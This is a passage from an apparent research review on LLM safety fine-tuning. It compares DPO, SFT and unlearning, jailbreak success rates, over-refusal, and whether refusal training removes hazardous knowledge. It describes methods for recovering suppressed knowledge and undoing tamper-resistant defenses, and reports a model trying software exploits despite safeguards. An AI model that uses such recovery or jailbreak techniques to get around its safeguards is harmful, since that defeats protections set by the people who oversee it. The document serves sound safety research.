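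| D2O, own answers sampled without special instructions | 1.09 | 21.8 |

Training on rejected responses alone reduced harmfulness more than training on chosen responses alone, and nearly as much as training on both. This is evidence that rejected responses matter for safety, at least when the chosen ones are noisy. The loss function also mattered, since gradient ascent on the same rejected responses barely reduced harmfulness.

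The largest improvements, however, came from better *chosen* responses. Under ordinary DPO, replacing the human-chosen answers with the model's own lowered harmfulness from −1.02 to −2.97, although there were also more of the model's answers. Duan and colleagues gave the model instructions, some of them moral, for writing these answers. When they left the instructions out, D2O hardly reduced harmfulness. D2O therefore uses only negative human labels, but it still depends on good responses to train toward.

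A further test on another model used GPT-4o to select higher-quality answers as the chosen responses. The harmfulness score barely changed, from −15.13 to −15.35, while the helpfulness score rose from −2.16 to 0.78. Once the chosen responses are reasonably safe, improving them further may mainly affect helpfulness. None of these tests involved jailbreaks, and average scores from a reward model can miss rare harmful outputs.

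*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026) makes a more general case for negative feedback, without new experiments. Cheng argues that people's preferences depend on context and can never be fully specified, while safety violations and factual errors are distinct, checkable and finite in number. In Cheng's account, each new prohibition removes some bad responses without bringing back any that were removed earlier, so enough prohibitions should leave only acceptable responses.

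The argument works better for rules than for training examples. A rule against toxic-gas recipes covers every possible wording, but a rejected response is a single text. Lowering the probability of that text can raise the probability of other recipes, as the squeezing effect shows, so the set of likely harmful answers may not keep shrinking.

The experimental support is also weaker than Cheng suggests. Cheng cites D2O as a method that learns only from dispreferred responses, but it fails unless those responses are contrasted with well-prompted answers. Another example is Constitutional AI, in which a model revises its answers according to written principles. Many of these are prohibitions, but the SFT stage trains the model to imitate the revised, safe answers. Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone need positive feedback. The results of Zhang and colleagues suggest that safety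 needs it too, if the model is to say anything sensible when it declines.

### Transfer between categories of harm

Rejected examples cannot cover every kind of harm, so their value depends on whether training on them also suppresses kinds that are missing from the data. A direct test would keep refusals for every category, leave one category out of the rejected responses, and measure whether harmful answers in that category still become rarer. None of these groups ran this test, but several ran similar ones.

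The title of Zhang and colleagues' paper refers to this kind of transfer, in which a model that unlearns how to steal also becomes less able to explain how to make a bomb. Their main test is less demanding because they split the HarmBench requests at random, so the test requests are new but probably belong to the same broad categories as the training ones.

Some of the transfer comes from shared phrasing. After Safe Unlearning, the probability that the model began its response with "Here" fell from 23% to almost zero for one unseen harmful request, but stayed at 93% for a question about business etiquette. The model had learned to avoid a compliant opening when the request was harmful. The effect went beyond openings, since specific harmful steps absent from the training data also became much less likely.

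Zhang and colleagues also tested Safe Unlearning on 16 risk categories from another benchmark, using 15 questions per category and a GCG attack. It worked less well where the harm was implicit, as in some discriminatory requests, or depended on context or policy, as with some questions about privacy. Persuasive articles for a harmful cause were also difficult, because there are so many ways to write one. These failures count against Cheng's view of safety violations as a finite list, which fits working instructions for a toxic gas fairly well but doesn't fit many other harms.

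Safety training can transfer to other categories of request without rejected responses. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with a model trained only to be helpful, which gave unsafe responses more than 90% of the time. They fine-tuned copies of it on 500 helpful examples and 500 safe responses to a single category of request. One set of copies was trained on harassment requests, with any involving weapons removed, and another on requests about illegal acts, with any involving misinformation removed.

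All these narrowly trained models became much safer, both in general and in the category removed from their training data. The smallest drop in harmful responses was about 56 percentage points. The models weren't trained on rejected responses, so the safe responses must have caused the transfer. Safe responses may therefore also explain the transfer that Guan and colleagues found after training on pairs. However, the starting model had no safety training, so it had much more room to improve than a typical assistant.

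Orgad and colleagues provide evidence that different kinds of harmful answers share a mechanism. They used harmful responses from one category to identify the weights that most helped produce them, excluded those important for ordinary tasks, and set the remaining ones to zero, which changed at most about 0.001% of the model's weights. For each test, they removed examples that overlapped with the test category. Zeroing the weights behind malware answers, for instance, also sharply reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, even when an attack had disabled refusal.

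This experiment edited the weights of an already trained model, so it doesn't show that suppressing one category of harmful answers during training has the same effect. But if the same weights support many kinds of harmful answers, suppressing one kind could plausibly suppress others. The weights for harmful answers barely overlapped with those for a harmless trivia task, which may be why suppression can spread across harms without ruining the model's other abilities.

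Orgad and colleagues also followed one model, OLMo-3-7B, through its training stages. After SFT, they could reduce harmful answers without much damage to other abilities, but only while refusal was intact. From the DPO stage onward, they could do so even with refusal removed. This suggests that preference pairs change how a model produces harmful answers in a way that SFT does not. They caution that the effects of safety training are hard to separate from those of further training. A run that continued SFT instead of switching to DPO would be a useful control.

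Finished models still score much higher in some safety categories than in others. *aiXamine* (2026) reports that Grok 3 scored above 90 in two safety categories of one test and below 70 in three others. Across models, the average difference between a model's best and worst categories was 16.8 points on safety alignment and 47 on jailbreak robustness. Some categories may have harder test questions, but gaps this large make it risky to assume that rejected examples of one harm will suppress others.

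## Hard prompts and the cost in refused harmless requests

Developers collecting safety data also have to choose prompts, and models fail on some much more often than on others. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) trained models on the jailbreak prompts that most often worked on them. Jailbreaks succeeded far less often afterwards, even though the training used no rejected responses. But the models also began to refuse most harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks. Adding rejected responses can make these refusals more or less common, depending on which responses the developer rejects.

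### Measuring how hard a prompt is

Gupta and colleagues took 5,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection of mostly long role-play jailbreaks. They sampled 64 answers to each prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and three judge models voted on whether each answer was harmful. Hardness, $h$, describes a prompt rather than a rejected response. It is the share of the prompt's answers that were judged harmful, so 6 harmful answers out of 64 give an $h$ of 9.4%.

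Of the 5,000 prompts, 2,607 never drew a harmful answer and five always did. The other 2,388 became the training pool. For each one, the researchers picked one of the model's own safe answers at random and used it for SFT. They used the harmful answers only to score the prompts. Some of the 2,607 excluded prompts may still be able to draw a harmful answer, since 64 answers per prompt can easily miss a rare harmful one.

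There is a mathematical reason to expect more from hard prompts. Averaged over the model's own safe answers to a prompt, the first SFT update pushes in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta,\;y\text{ safe}}\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right] = \nabla_\theta\log(1-h) = -\frac{h}{1-h}\,\nabla_\theta\log h.$$

Training on safe responses thus pushes against harmful answers in proportion to their odds, $h/(1-h)$. The odds are 1 for a prompt with a hardness of 50%, but only 1/63 for a prompt that drew one harmful answer in 64. Rejecting the model's own harmful answers would instead push in the direction $-\nabla_\theta\log h$ at full strength, however rare those answers are. In theory, rejected responses therefore have the biggest advantage over safe ones where harmful answers are rarest. But this holds only on average and at the start of training, and the developer still has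 to find a harmful answer to reject.

### What the hardest half adds

Gupta and colleagues compared the hardest half of the pool with a random half. In further runs, they alternated the same harmful prompts with an equal number of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, each paired with the model's own helpful answer. The table shows the results in percent, with figures for two test sets in the middle column.

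| Training prompts | ASR on WildJailbreak | Refusal of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks | Refusal of plain harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.5 | 22.4, 20.2 | 4.5 |
| Plain harmless prompts only | 12.8 | 32.4, 28.4 | 4.7 |
| Hardest half | 2.1 | 83.8, 80.4 | 32.0 |
| Random half | 3.1 | 78.6, 74.3 | 35.7 |
| Hardest half, mixed | 5.1 | 49.0, 51.2 | 14.3 |
| Random half, mixed | 7.9 | 30.0, 39.8 | 16.7 |

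Without harmless prompts, the hardest half and the random half both cut ASR to 3.1% or less, which left little room for harder prompts to help. Mixing in harmless prompts raised ASR again, and it was then 2.8 percentage points lower with the hardest half than with the random half. The gap was larger for the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, whose ASR rose from 1.1% to 3.4% with the hardest half and from 0.9% to 6.8% with the random half.

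This explanation fits the smaller model better than the larger one. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the hardest half lowered ASR by about a third relative to the random half in both settings, so mixing mainly made the same proportional gain easier to see. The comparison also understates the effect of hardness, because a random half contains about half of the hardest prompts. Comparing the hardest half with the easiest half would have been a stronger test. Training order also differed, because the hardest-half runs always began with the hardest prompts.

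In the mixed runs on the larger model, the hardest half prevented about three harmful answers per 100 jailbreaks, but caused 11 to 19 more refusals per 100 harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. Gupta and colleagues therefore describe hardness as shifting the balance toward safety, not as an improvement without a downside. A random half with fewer harmless prompts mixed in might have reached the same balance, but they did not test this.

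The safety gain on WildJailbreak after mixing also did not fully carry over to a second set of jailbreaks, WildGuardMix. The original model had an ASR of 3.2% on that set. The mixed runs scored 2.9% with the hardest half and 4.4% with the random half, which is slightly worse than before training.

### Why refusals spread to harmless requests

Training on plain harmless prompts raised refusal of harmless jailbreak-like prompts by 8 to 10 points, while training on harmful prompts raised it by 54 to 61 points. Most of the over-refusal therefore came from the harmful prompts and their safe answers. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) explain how such training can cause over-refusal even when every label is correct.

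Take a harmless question that looks dangerous, such as which household chemicals one should never mix. Let $m$ be the log-probability of a refusal minus that of a helpful answer. If $\bar g$ is the average SFT gradient on the harmful training prompts, one step of size $\eta$ changes $m$ by approximately

$$\Delta m \;\approx\; \eta\,\big\langle g_{\text{refuse}} - g_{\text{help}},\; \bar g\big\rangle,$$

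where $g_{\text{refuse}}$ and $g_{\text{help}}$ are the gradients for training the model to refuse the harmless question or to answer it. When Chen and colleagues measured these gradients on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the harmful prompts' gradients were more similar to $g_{\text{refuse}}$ than to $g_{\text{help}}$. Each step on harmful prompts thus makes refusing the harmless question more attractive. The gradients from different harmful prompts were also much alike, so their effects add up. Chen and colleagues note that refusals tend to repeat the same wording, which would help explain the similarity.

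Training on harmless prompts that share the suspicious features of harmful ones can reduce refusals of harmless requests. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 200 harmful prompts, 200 plainly harmless ones and 100 harmless ones that models tend to refuse. The share of questions it answered in OR-Bench-Hard, a difficult over-refusal test, rose from 26.5% to 66.0%, while its safety score on JailbreakBench stayed at 96%. Their own method raised the share to 77.0% at the same safety score. It removes the part of the helpful-answer gradients that lies along the main refusal directions and adds a contrastive loss that separates harmful prompts from harmless look-alikes inside the model.

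The choice of harmless prompts also affects over-refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) reports that over-refusal remained strong after adding harmless examples from a general-purpose dataset, while harmless examples built around the same cues as the harmful prompts gave a better balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. This supports Gupta and colleagues' decision to mix in prompts that look like jailbreaks.

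All these methods contrast prompts to teach a model which requests are harmful and which only look harmful. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) also uses contrastive learning to separate toxic prompts from ones that only seem toxic. The harmful prompt acts as a hard negative for the harmless one, and neither needs a rejected response. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) instead gives less weight to the harmful prompts that most resemble harmless prompts that models wrongly refuse. If the hardest jailbreaks often have this resemblance, that would help explain why training on them increased over-refusal, but Gupta and colleagues did not measure it.

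### The same safe answers with and without a rejected response

Gupta and colleagues had the model's harmful answers but didn't try rejecting them. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) ran a close equivalent of that experiment in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They looked for harmful requests that a model refused when asked plainly but answered with a jailbreak added, then used SFT to train the model to give the same refusal to the jailbroken version. This is a form of *consistency training*, which teaches a model to behave the same way whether or not a prompt contains irrelevant additions. Like Gupta and colleagues' method, it uses the model's own safe answers and no rejected ones.

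Their DPO baseline used the same kind of refusal for the chosen response and added the model's own answer to the jailbreak as the rejected one. The table shows results in percent before training, after consistency training and after DPO. The last column covers harmless WildJailbreak prompts that resemble jailbreaks.

| Model | ASR on ClearHarm | ASR on WildGuardTest | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
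| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4, 2.1, 2.2 | 39.2, 16.8, 21.3 | 4.8, 7.8, 11.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3, 3.5, 1.8 | 44.4, 17.4, 13.3 | 6.7, 9.5, 11.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8, 33.7, 20.8 | 51.4, 20.3, 23.6 | 1.9, 7.6, 8.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4, 11.0, 5.6 | 55.5, 18.4, 14.1 | 2.9, 10.6, 23.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8, 2.9, 3.5 | 47.2, 8.4, 8.1 | 1.9, 26.9, 36.2 |

Training on safe answers alone produced most of the drop in attack success rate (ASR). Adding the rejected response lowered ASR further on both tests for the two 27-billion-parameter Gemma models, but gave mixed results for the smaller models and made almost no difference for Gemini. This weakly supports the view that rejected responses matter for jailbreak resistance, at least when the chosen responses already cover jailbroken prompts.

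DPO also led to more refusals of harmless prompts on all five models. The test had 105 prompts, so the difference is clearly larger than sampling error only for Gemma 3 27B. Neither method was consistently better on XSTest. Irpan and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each method and picked the run with the best balance of safety and helpfulness on other data. Some differences may therefore reflect where each chosen run fell on that trade-off.

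Changing which model wrote the chosen responses had effects of a similar size. Gemma 3 27B refused 30.1% of the harmless prompts when trained on refusals from the previous generation of Gemma, against 10.6% when trained on its own. The effect was reversed for Gemini, which refused 12.5% after training on an older model's answers and 26.9% after training on its own. Irpan and colleagues tried NPO on harmful answers alone, but could not get it to work well even after much tuning.

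Irpan and colleagues added no harmless prompts to their consistency training, yet it caused far less over-refusal than Gupta and colleagues saw when they left such prompts out. One likely reason is that Irpan and colleagues considered over-refusal when selecting their models. Gupta and colleagues' Llama model also refused about a fifth of jailbreak-like harmless prompts before training, whereas the Gemma and Gemini models refused 7% or fewer. The two groups used different judges, so their absolute figures are not strictly comparable.

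### The same pairs under different losses

How much over-refusal a rejected response causes also depends on the loss. *Suan* blames the over-refusal of DPO-type methods partly on continued training on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. DPO gives every pair the same starting weight, even if the safe response is already much more likely than the harmful one. The proposed alternative, also called Suan, replaces DPO's weight with

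$$w = \sigma\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)} - \tau\right),$$

which depends on the two responses' current probabilities. With the recommended $\tau = 1$, a pair whose safe response is 100 times as likely as the harmful one gets a weight of 0.004. If the harmful response is 100 times as likely, the weight is 0.97. A second term in the loss penalizes changes in either response's probability, up or down, to limit likelihood displacement.

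The experiments used eight base models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model went through SFT on general instructions, then preference training on PKU-SafeRLHF. The table shows the published results, in percent, averaged over the eight models. IPO is a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two responses instead of an ever larger one.

| Training | ASR on HarmBench | Over-refusal on OR-Bench | Over-refusal on XSTest |
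|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on general instructions | 39.6 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Then DPO | 4.8 | 31.7 | 25.3 |
| Then IPO | 26.3 | 4.0 | 7.1 |
| Then Suan | 11.6 | 4.0 | 7.4 |

On OR-Bench, over-refusal ranged from 11.1% to 45.4% after DPO and from 3.3% to 5.0% after Suan, so rejecting harmful responses doesn't have to cause severe over-refusal. IPO caused about as much over-refusal as Suan but left ASR more than twice as high, which suggests that Suan's advantage isn't just a result of weaker training.

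Suan is still less safe than DPO by these measures. Its ASR was higher in 31 of 32 comparisons across four sets of harmful requests. One possible cause is that its weight compares the probabilities of whole texts, which get smaller as the text gets longer. A short refusal can therefore be far more likely than any single long harmful answer, even if the model almost always complies. Suan would then treat the pair as already learned.

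The size of DPO's over-refusal may also be unrepresentative. The DPO runs used the same peak learning rate as SFT, $2\times10^{-4}$, which is high for DPO, while the developers tuned Suan's settings partly on XSTest. Because the SFT stage contained no dedicated safety data, the results don't show whether the safe chosen responses or the harmful rejected ones caused the extra refusals.

### Rejecting needless refusals

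Developers can reduce over-refusal directly by using needless refusals of harmless questions, such as the one about which chemicals not to mix, as rejected examples. *POROver* (Karaman, Zabir and colleagues, 2024) uses preference optimization for this, and *EVOREFUSE* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares it with SFT.

Wu and colleagues used an evolutionary search to rewrite prompts so that they stayed harmless but were likely to trigger refusals. One example is a request for a recipe for a "dangerous" cake that could "explode" with flavor. GPT-4o wrote a helpful answer and a refusal for each of 3,000 such prompts. The researchers combined this data with a safety dataset and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using either SFT on the good answers or DPO on the pairs. The table shows refusal rates in percent, measured first by matching stock refusal phrases and then by a GPT classifier. HarmBench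 and JailbreakV contain harmful requests, while the XSTest prompts used here are harmless.

| Training | HarmBench | JailbreakV | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 94, 95 | 53, 60 | 11, 10 |
| SFT on safety data only | 100, 100 | 81, 81 | 47, 55 |
| SFT with harmless look-alikes | 96, 96 | 74, 74 | 6, 7 |
| DPO with harmless look-alikes | 89, 95 | 66, 67 | 2, 5 |

Helpful answers to look-alike prompts again accounted for most of the reduction in over-refusal. They cut the rate on XSTest from 55% to 7% by the classifier's count, and DPO lowered it only to 5%. The model also refused fewer harmful JailbreakV prompts after DPO (67%) than after SFT (74%). DPO appeared to reduce refusals on HarmBench too, but that drop nearly disappears under the classifier, probably because the model still declined but used fewer stock phrases. The DPO run used half the learning rate of the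 SFT run, so the rejected refusals may not account for all these differences.

Using a refusal as a rejected example should make most other refusals less likely, because refusals use a small set of similar phrases. But the same phrases are the right response to harmful requests, so this training can also weaken safety, as Yoon, Jeung and colleagues found. Wu and colleagues kept safety data in the training set, and their DPO model still refused more JailbreakV prompts than the original model did.

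## Hazardous knowledge that remains after training

A model that refuses every request for toxic-gas instructions may still know how to make the gas. Refusal rates and attack success rates measure what a model writes in response to particular prompts, so they don't show whether a model that withholds the instructions knows them.

Hazardous knowledge that remains after training matters most in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. An attacker can remove a downloaded model's refusals with a little further training, without needing a clever prompt, and then get whatever hazardous knowledge is still in the model. The attacker has to find any missing material elsewhere and train the model on it.

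Conversely, a model may attempt a dangerous task but lack the ability to complete it. TechInformed reports that in official tests, safeguards did not stop Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, from trying to exploit software flaws. But it did not manage to run code of its choosing in any of 41 tasks on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the strongest comparison models did so in 20 tasks on average.

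### Looking for knowledge behind a refusal

The simplest test for remaining hazardous knowledge is a multiple-choice benchmark such as WMDP, whose biology part has 1,273 questions. The test works even if the model refuses to answer, because researchers can ignore the written response and take whichever of the letters A to D has the highest probability under the model.

A score near 25%, the level of guessing, doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge being tested. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that redirects a model's internal activity while it runs, without changing its weights. This lowered the score on the cybersecurity part of WMDP from 43.1% to 26.5% and barely affected general knowledge. The cybersecurity knowledge was still in the weights, so switching the method off would restore the score. For methods that do change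 the weights, *K-Bench* (2026) criticizes the assumption that answers to test questions are enough to reveal leftover knowledge.

A score far below 25% can even be a sign of knowledge, since a model that reliably avoids the right answers must have some way to identify them. It can also mean that the model isn't giving usable answers. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) found that rewording the questions or adding five worked examples could raise accuracy more than tenfold on models that had supposedly forgotten the material, so accuracy in those cases must have started below 10%.

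Researchers can also read the model's internal activations. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to detect something, such as toxic language, from those activations. The *logit lens* applies the model's final output step to activations from partway through the model, which gives the answer the model would produce if it stopped there. If the right answer appears in the middle layers but not the last one, the later layers are suppressing it.

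The most demanding tests try to bring the ability back, usually with brief further training. But this training can teach the model new facts as well as uncover ones that remain, so a recovery test is most convincing when the training material doesn't contain the answers.

### What DPO changes inside a model

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for what DPO does to the parts of a model that produce toxic language. They used GPT-2 Medium, a small older model. Each of its 24 layers has 4,096 neurons, which together add

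$$\sum_i m_i\,v_i, \qquad m_i = \sigma(k_i\cdot x)$$

to the model's internal state $x$. The key vector $k_i$ determines how strongly neuron $i$ fires in a given state, and the value vector $v_i$ is what the neuron adds when it does. Here $\sigma$ is the neuron's activation function, not the function in the DPO loss.

Lee and colleagues trained a probe to recognize toxic comments, then searched for neurons whose value vectors pointed in the same direction as the probe. When they converted these vectors into words, most of the words were insults and obscenities. They then ran DPO on pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences, where the chosen continuation was ordinary and the rejected one was toxic.

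After DPO, the average toxicity score on provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but the toxic neurons hardly changed. Each set of parameters had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its values before DPO. Tiny changes across many earlier layers added up to a shift in $x$, and the toxic neurons fired less on the shifted $x$.

This suggested an easy way to undo the training. Suppose a toxic neuron's $k_i\cdot x$ was 2 before DPO and is 0.2 afterward. Multiplying $k_i$ by ten brings it back to 2. Lee and colleagues did this to seven neurons, and the toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO, with no loss of fluency. They concluded that DPO bypasses the ability to write toxic text rather than removing it.

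The reversal shows that the toxic neurons still work. It is weaker evidence that DPO worked mainly by bypassing them, because amplifying seven toxic neurons tenfold might make any model more toxic, even one never trained with DPO.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested this directly on four models. They took each model as it was before DPO and set selected neurons to the average activations they had after DPO. If quieter toxic neurons explained the whole effect, changing only those neurons should have lowered toxicity as much as DPO did. The table shows average toxicity scores:

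| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | 256 most toxic neurons changed | Four groups changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons account for about 24% of DPO's effect on GPT-2, the model that Lee and colleagues studied, and only about 3% on Llama. Most of the effect comes from small changes in the activity of a very large number of neurons. DPO makes the ones that promote toxic language less active and the ones that suppress it more active.

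The last column of the table covers all four groups of neurons whose activity moved in the less toxic direction. Together they reproduce at least 85% of DPO's effect, and they exceed it on GPT-2 and Mistral. This makes sense because the four groups exclude the nearly half of all neurons whose activity moved in the opposite direction.

This finding changes where the suppression is thought to happen, but it isn't evidence that DPO removes anything. Yang and colleagues also found that DPO barely changed the weights, and they matched or beat its reduction in toxicity by editing activations directly, without training the model. Suppression spread over so many neurons may be harder to reverse by adjusting seven of them, but fine-tuning can adjust them all at once.

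Toxicity is also a poor proxy for hazardous knowledge, because a model needs few facts to write an insult, while working instructions for making a toxic gas depend on getting particular facts right. DPO might bypass a model's ability to write in a toxic tone without removing it, but still damage the facts the model has stored.

### Several directions for refusal

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, studied a case closer to hazardous requests. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse jailbreaks, once with SFT and once with DPO. They fitted a linear rule, $Wx+b$, that predicts the model's activations after training from its activations $x$ before training. The main components of $W-I$ show the directions in which training moved the activations, in order of importance.

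One dominant direction predicted whether the model would refuse. Smaller directions corresponded to features of jailbreaks, such as fictional framing, role-play or an instruction to begin with a cheerful "happy to help". Some of these strengthened the refusal direction, while the one for fictional framing weakened it. Deleting the words that triggered the smaller directions from a harmful request made the trained model less likely to refuse. The training had mainly taught the model to recognize suspicious requests, and a request without the usual signs could go undetected.

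Comparing SFT with DPO is relevant because only DPO uses rejected responses. In the model's last layer, a single direction captured nearly all of the change from SFT, while the change from DPO was spread over more directions than in any earlier layer. Pan, Liu and colleagues suggest that training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses leads to more varied outputs. The wider spread doesn't show that DPO removes more knowledge, because they measured it at the first word of the response, where the model starts either to refuse or to comply, and knowledge of a recipe may not be active until much later.

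### Hidden or removed

*Unlearning* methods aim to go further than refusal training and take the knowledge out of the model. The best known was introduced together with WMDP by Li, Pan and colleagues and is called representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). It trains the model to replace its internal activations on hazardous text with something meaningless, while keeping its activations on other text as they were:

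$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in\text{hazardous}}\big\lVert h_\theta(x) - c\,u\big\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in\text{harmless}}\big\lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\text{ref}}(x)\big\rVert^2.$$

Here $h_\theta(x)$ is the activation at a chosen layer, $h_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the same activation in the original model, $u$ is a fixed random direction and $c$ is a large number. RMU needs only the two collections of text, without chosen or rejected responses.

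Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, proposed a strict definition of removal. Take a fact that nobody could guess from other facts, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If $Y$ is the correct answer, $\theta$ the original weights and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning, the method has removed the fact only if

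$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information. In other words, the weights after unlearning should not differ in any predictable way according to which answer is right.

This definition has an awkward consequence for rejected responses, which Deeb and Roger do not discuss. Suppose a model contains no information about which year is right, and a developer trains it to reject the correct one, 1948. The model now answers "1949" nine times out of ten. Anyone who knows how the developer trained it can infer that the answer is 1948, so the training has stored the fact in the weights as a tendency to avoid the correct answer. Training against a correct answer can make a model less useful to a casual user without removing the knowledge from the model.

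Nobody can measure the mutual information directly, so Deeb and Roger approximate it with a recovery test. They apply unlearning to a set of independent facts, retrain the model on four-fifths of them, and test it on the remaining fifth. Because the facts are independent, the retraining can't teach the model the answers to the test questions, so any improvement must come from knowledge that was already in the model. As a check, they gave the same retraining to a model that had never seen the invented birthdays in one of their datasets, and it scored at most 31.2%.

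One study tested RMU and two other unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B, one that trains the model against the correct text and one that trains it on wrong answers. In every case where the model had learned the facts during pretraining, retraining brought accuracy back to at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same retraining. This held even when unlearning badly damaged the model's other knowledge.

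The 88% figure slightly overstates the recovery because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 64% and the retrained one 56%, the ratio would be 88%, but the retrained model would have regained 31 of the original's 39 points above chance, or about 80%. Most of the knowledge remained by either measure.

The test can also miss hidden knowledge if a method hides each fact separately, because uncovering some facts would not help to uncover others. When Deeb and Roger built a model that hid specific birthdays but gave others, retraining still raised its accuracy on the hidden ones from 35% to 83%, though they warn that this may not carry over to more natural cases. The test also covers only separate facts, and they doubt it could work for a skill such as programming, where practice on one task helps with the next.

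### DPO against two unlearning methods

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compared ordinary safety training with DPO to two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, on the same hazardous material. NPO needs no example refusals. The tested models were versions of Zephyr-7B, an open model that scored 64.4% on WMDP's biology questions.

For DPO, GPT-4 wrote questions based on hazardous documents. The chosen response was one of 80 stock refusals, and the rejected response was the full correct answer. For questions about harmless material, the chosen response was the correct answer and the rejected response was a refusal. NPO used the same hazardous answers, plus harmless examples to preserve the model's other knowledge.

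All three models then scored close to chance. Łucki and colleagues tried to recover the knowledge in several ways, most of which left the weights alone. The table shows the resulting scores on the biology questions, in percent:

| Test | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after training | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Logit lens, best layer | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| Removing the directions that training added | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
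| Removing the weights most responsible for the hiding | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Optimized text in front of the question | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Fine-tuning on 5 hazardous examples | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Fine-tuning on 10 harmless examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |

In the last row, training on ten examples that contained no hazardous material restored about 80% of the knowledge DPO had appeared to remove, compared with 92% for RMU and 66% for NPO. Training on 1,000 harmless examples restored all of it in all three models. DPO had appeared to remove the most knowledge of the three methods, but it had mostly trained the model not to reveal that knowledge.

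The table also shows that relying on one test can be misleading. RMU looks by far the safest of the three methods under the logit lens because it scrambles the activations that the lens reads. But it is the worst of the three once someone finds and removes the directions that cause the scrambling, because the model then scores as well as it did before RMU.

NPO held up better than DPO in all six recovery tests, although both made the same hazardous answers less likely. This may be because DPO can lower its loss by making the refusal more likely, so it doesn't have to reduce the probability of the hazardous answer as much. DPO also did more damage to general knowledge, so its weaker result doesn't simply reflect gentler training. MMLU scores fell from 58.1% to 49.7% with DPO, 52.1% with NPO and 57.1% with RMU.

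This is some evidence that training hides knowledge better when it concentrates on the rejected answer, but it is far from conclusive because the two runs also used different losses and different mixes of harmless data. NPO's advantage over DPO was only 3 points against the optimized text, but about 10 points after fine-tuning on five hazardous examples.

### What has changed since 2024

Newer methods are harder to reverse in some conditions, but the basic result has held up. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, retrained models that had been through about ten different methods and recorded how quickly the biology score came back. All the models were versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, made a great difference. These are some of their results, with scores in percent:

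| Method | Score before retraining | Low learning rate ($10^{-6}$) | Higher learning rate ($10^{-5}$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 25.9 | 55.8 after 510 steps | 63.4 after 30 steps |
| NPO | 28.2 | 50.6 after 510 steps | 61.6 after 40 steps |
| Circuit breakers | 25.1 | 59.5 after 300 steps | 61.0 after 23 steps |
| TAR | 29.0 | 30.7 after 510 steps | 63.8 after 66 steps |

Tampering attack resistance (TAR) trains a model against simulated attempts to fine-tune it. It appears to work at the low learning rate, where the score had hardly moved after 510 steps. At ten times that rate, the protection was gone after 66 steps. An attacker can easily try several learning rates, so the lowest resistance among them is the relevant measure.

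Some of the regained score may come from new learning, because this kind of retraining can teach hazardous material as well as uncover it. But a model is unlikely to learn much of a field of biology from nothing in a few dozen steps, so most of the regained score probably comes from knowledge it already had.

Slow recovery of knowledge during retraining does not prove that the knowledge was removed either. SpecDef, a method from Rosati and colleagues, makes a model harder to retrain without changing its outputs. For training to be stable, the step size can be at most about $1/L$, where $L$ measures how sharply the loss curves. SpecDef enlarges some of the numbers that determine $L$, then inserts extra layers that cancel the effect on the model's outputs. The usable step size becomes so small that training has almost no effect. The model still computes the same function, so none of its knowledge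 has been removed. Rosati and colleagues also prove that an informed attacker can undo this class of defenses by making the model somewhat larger.

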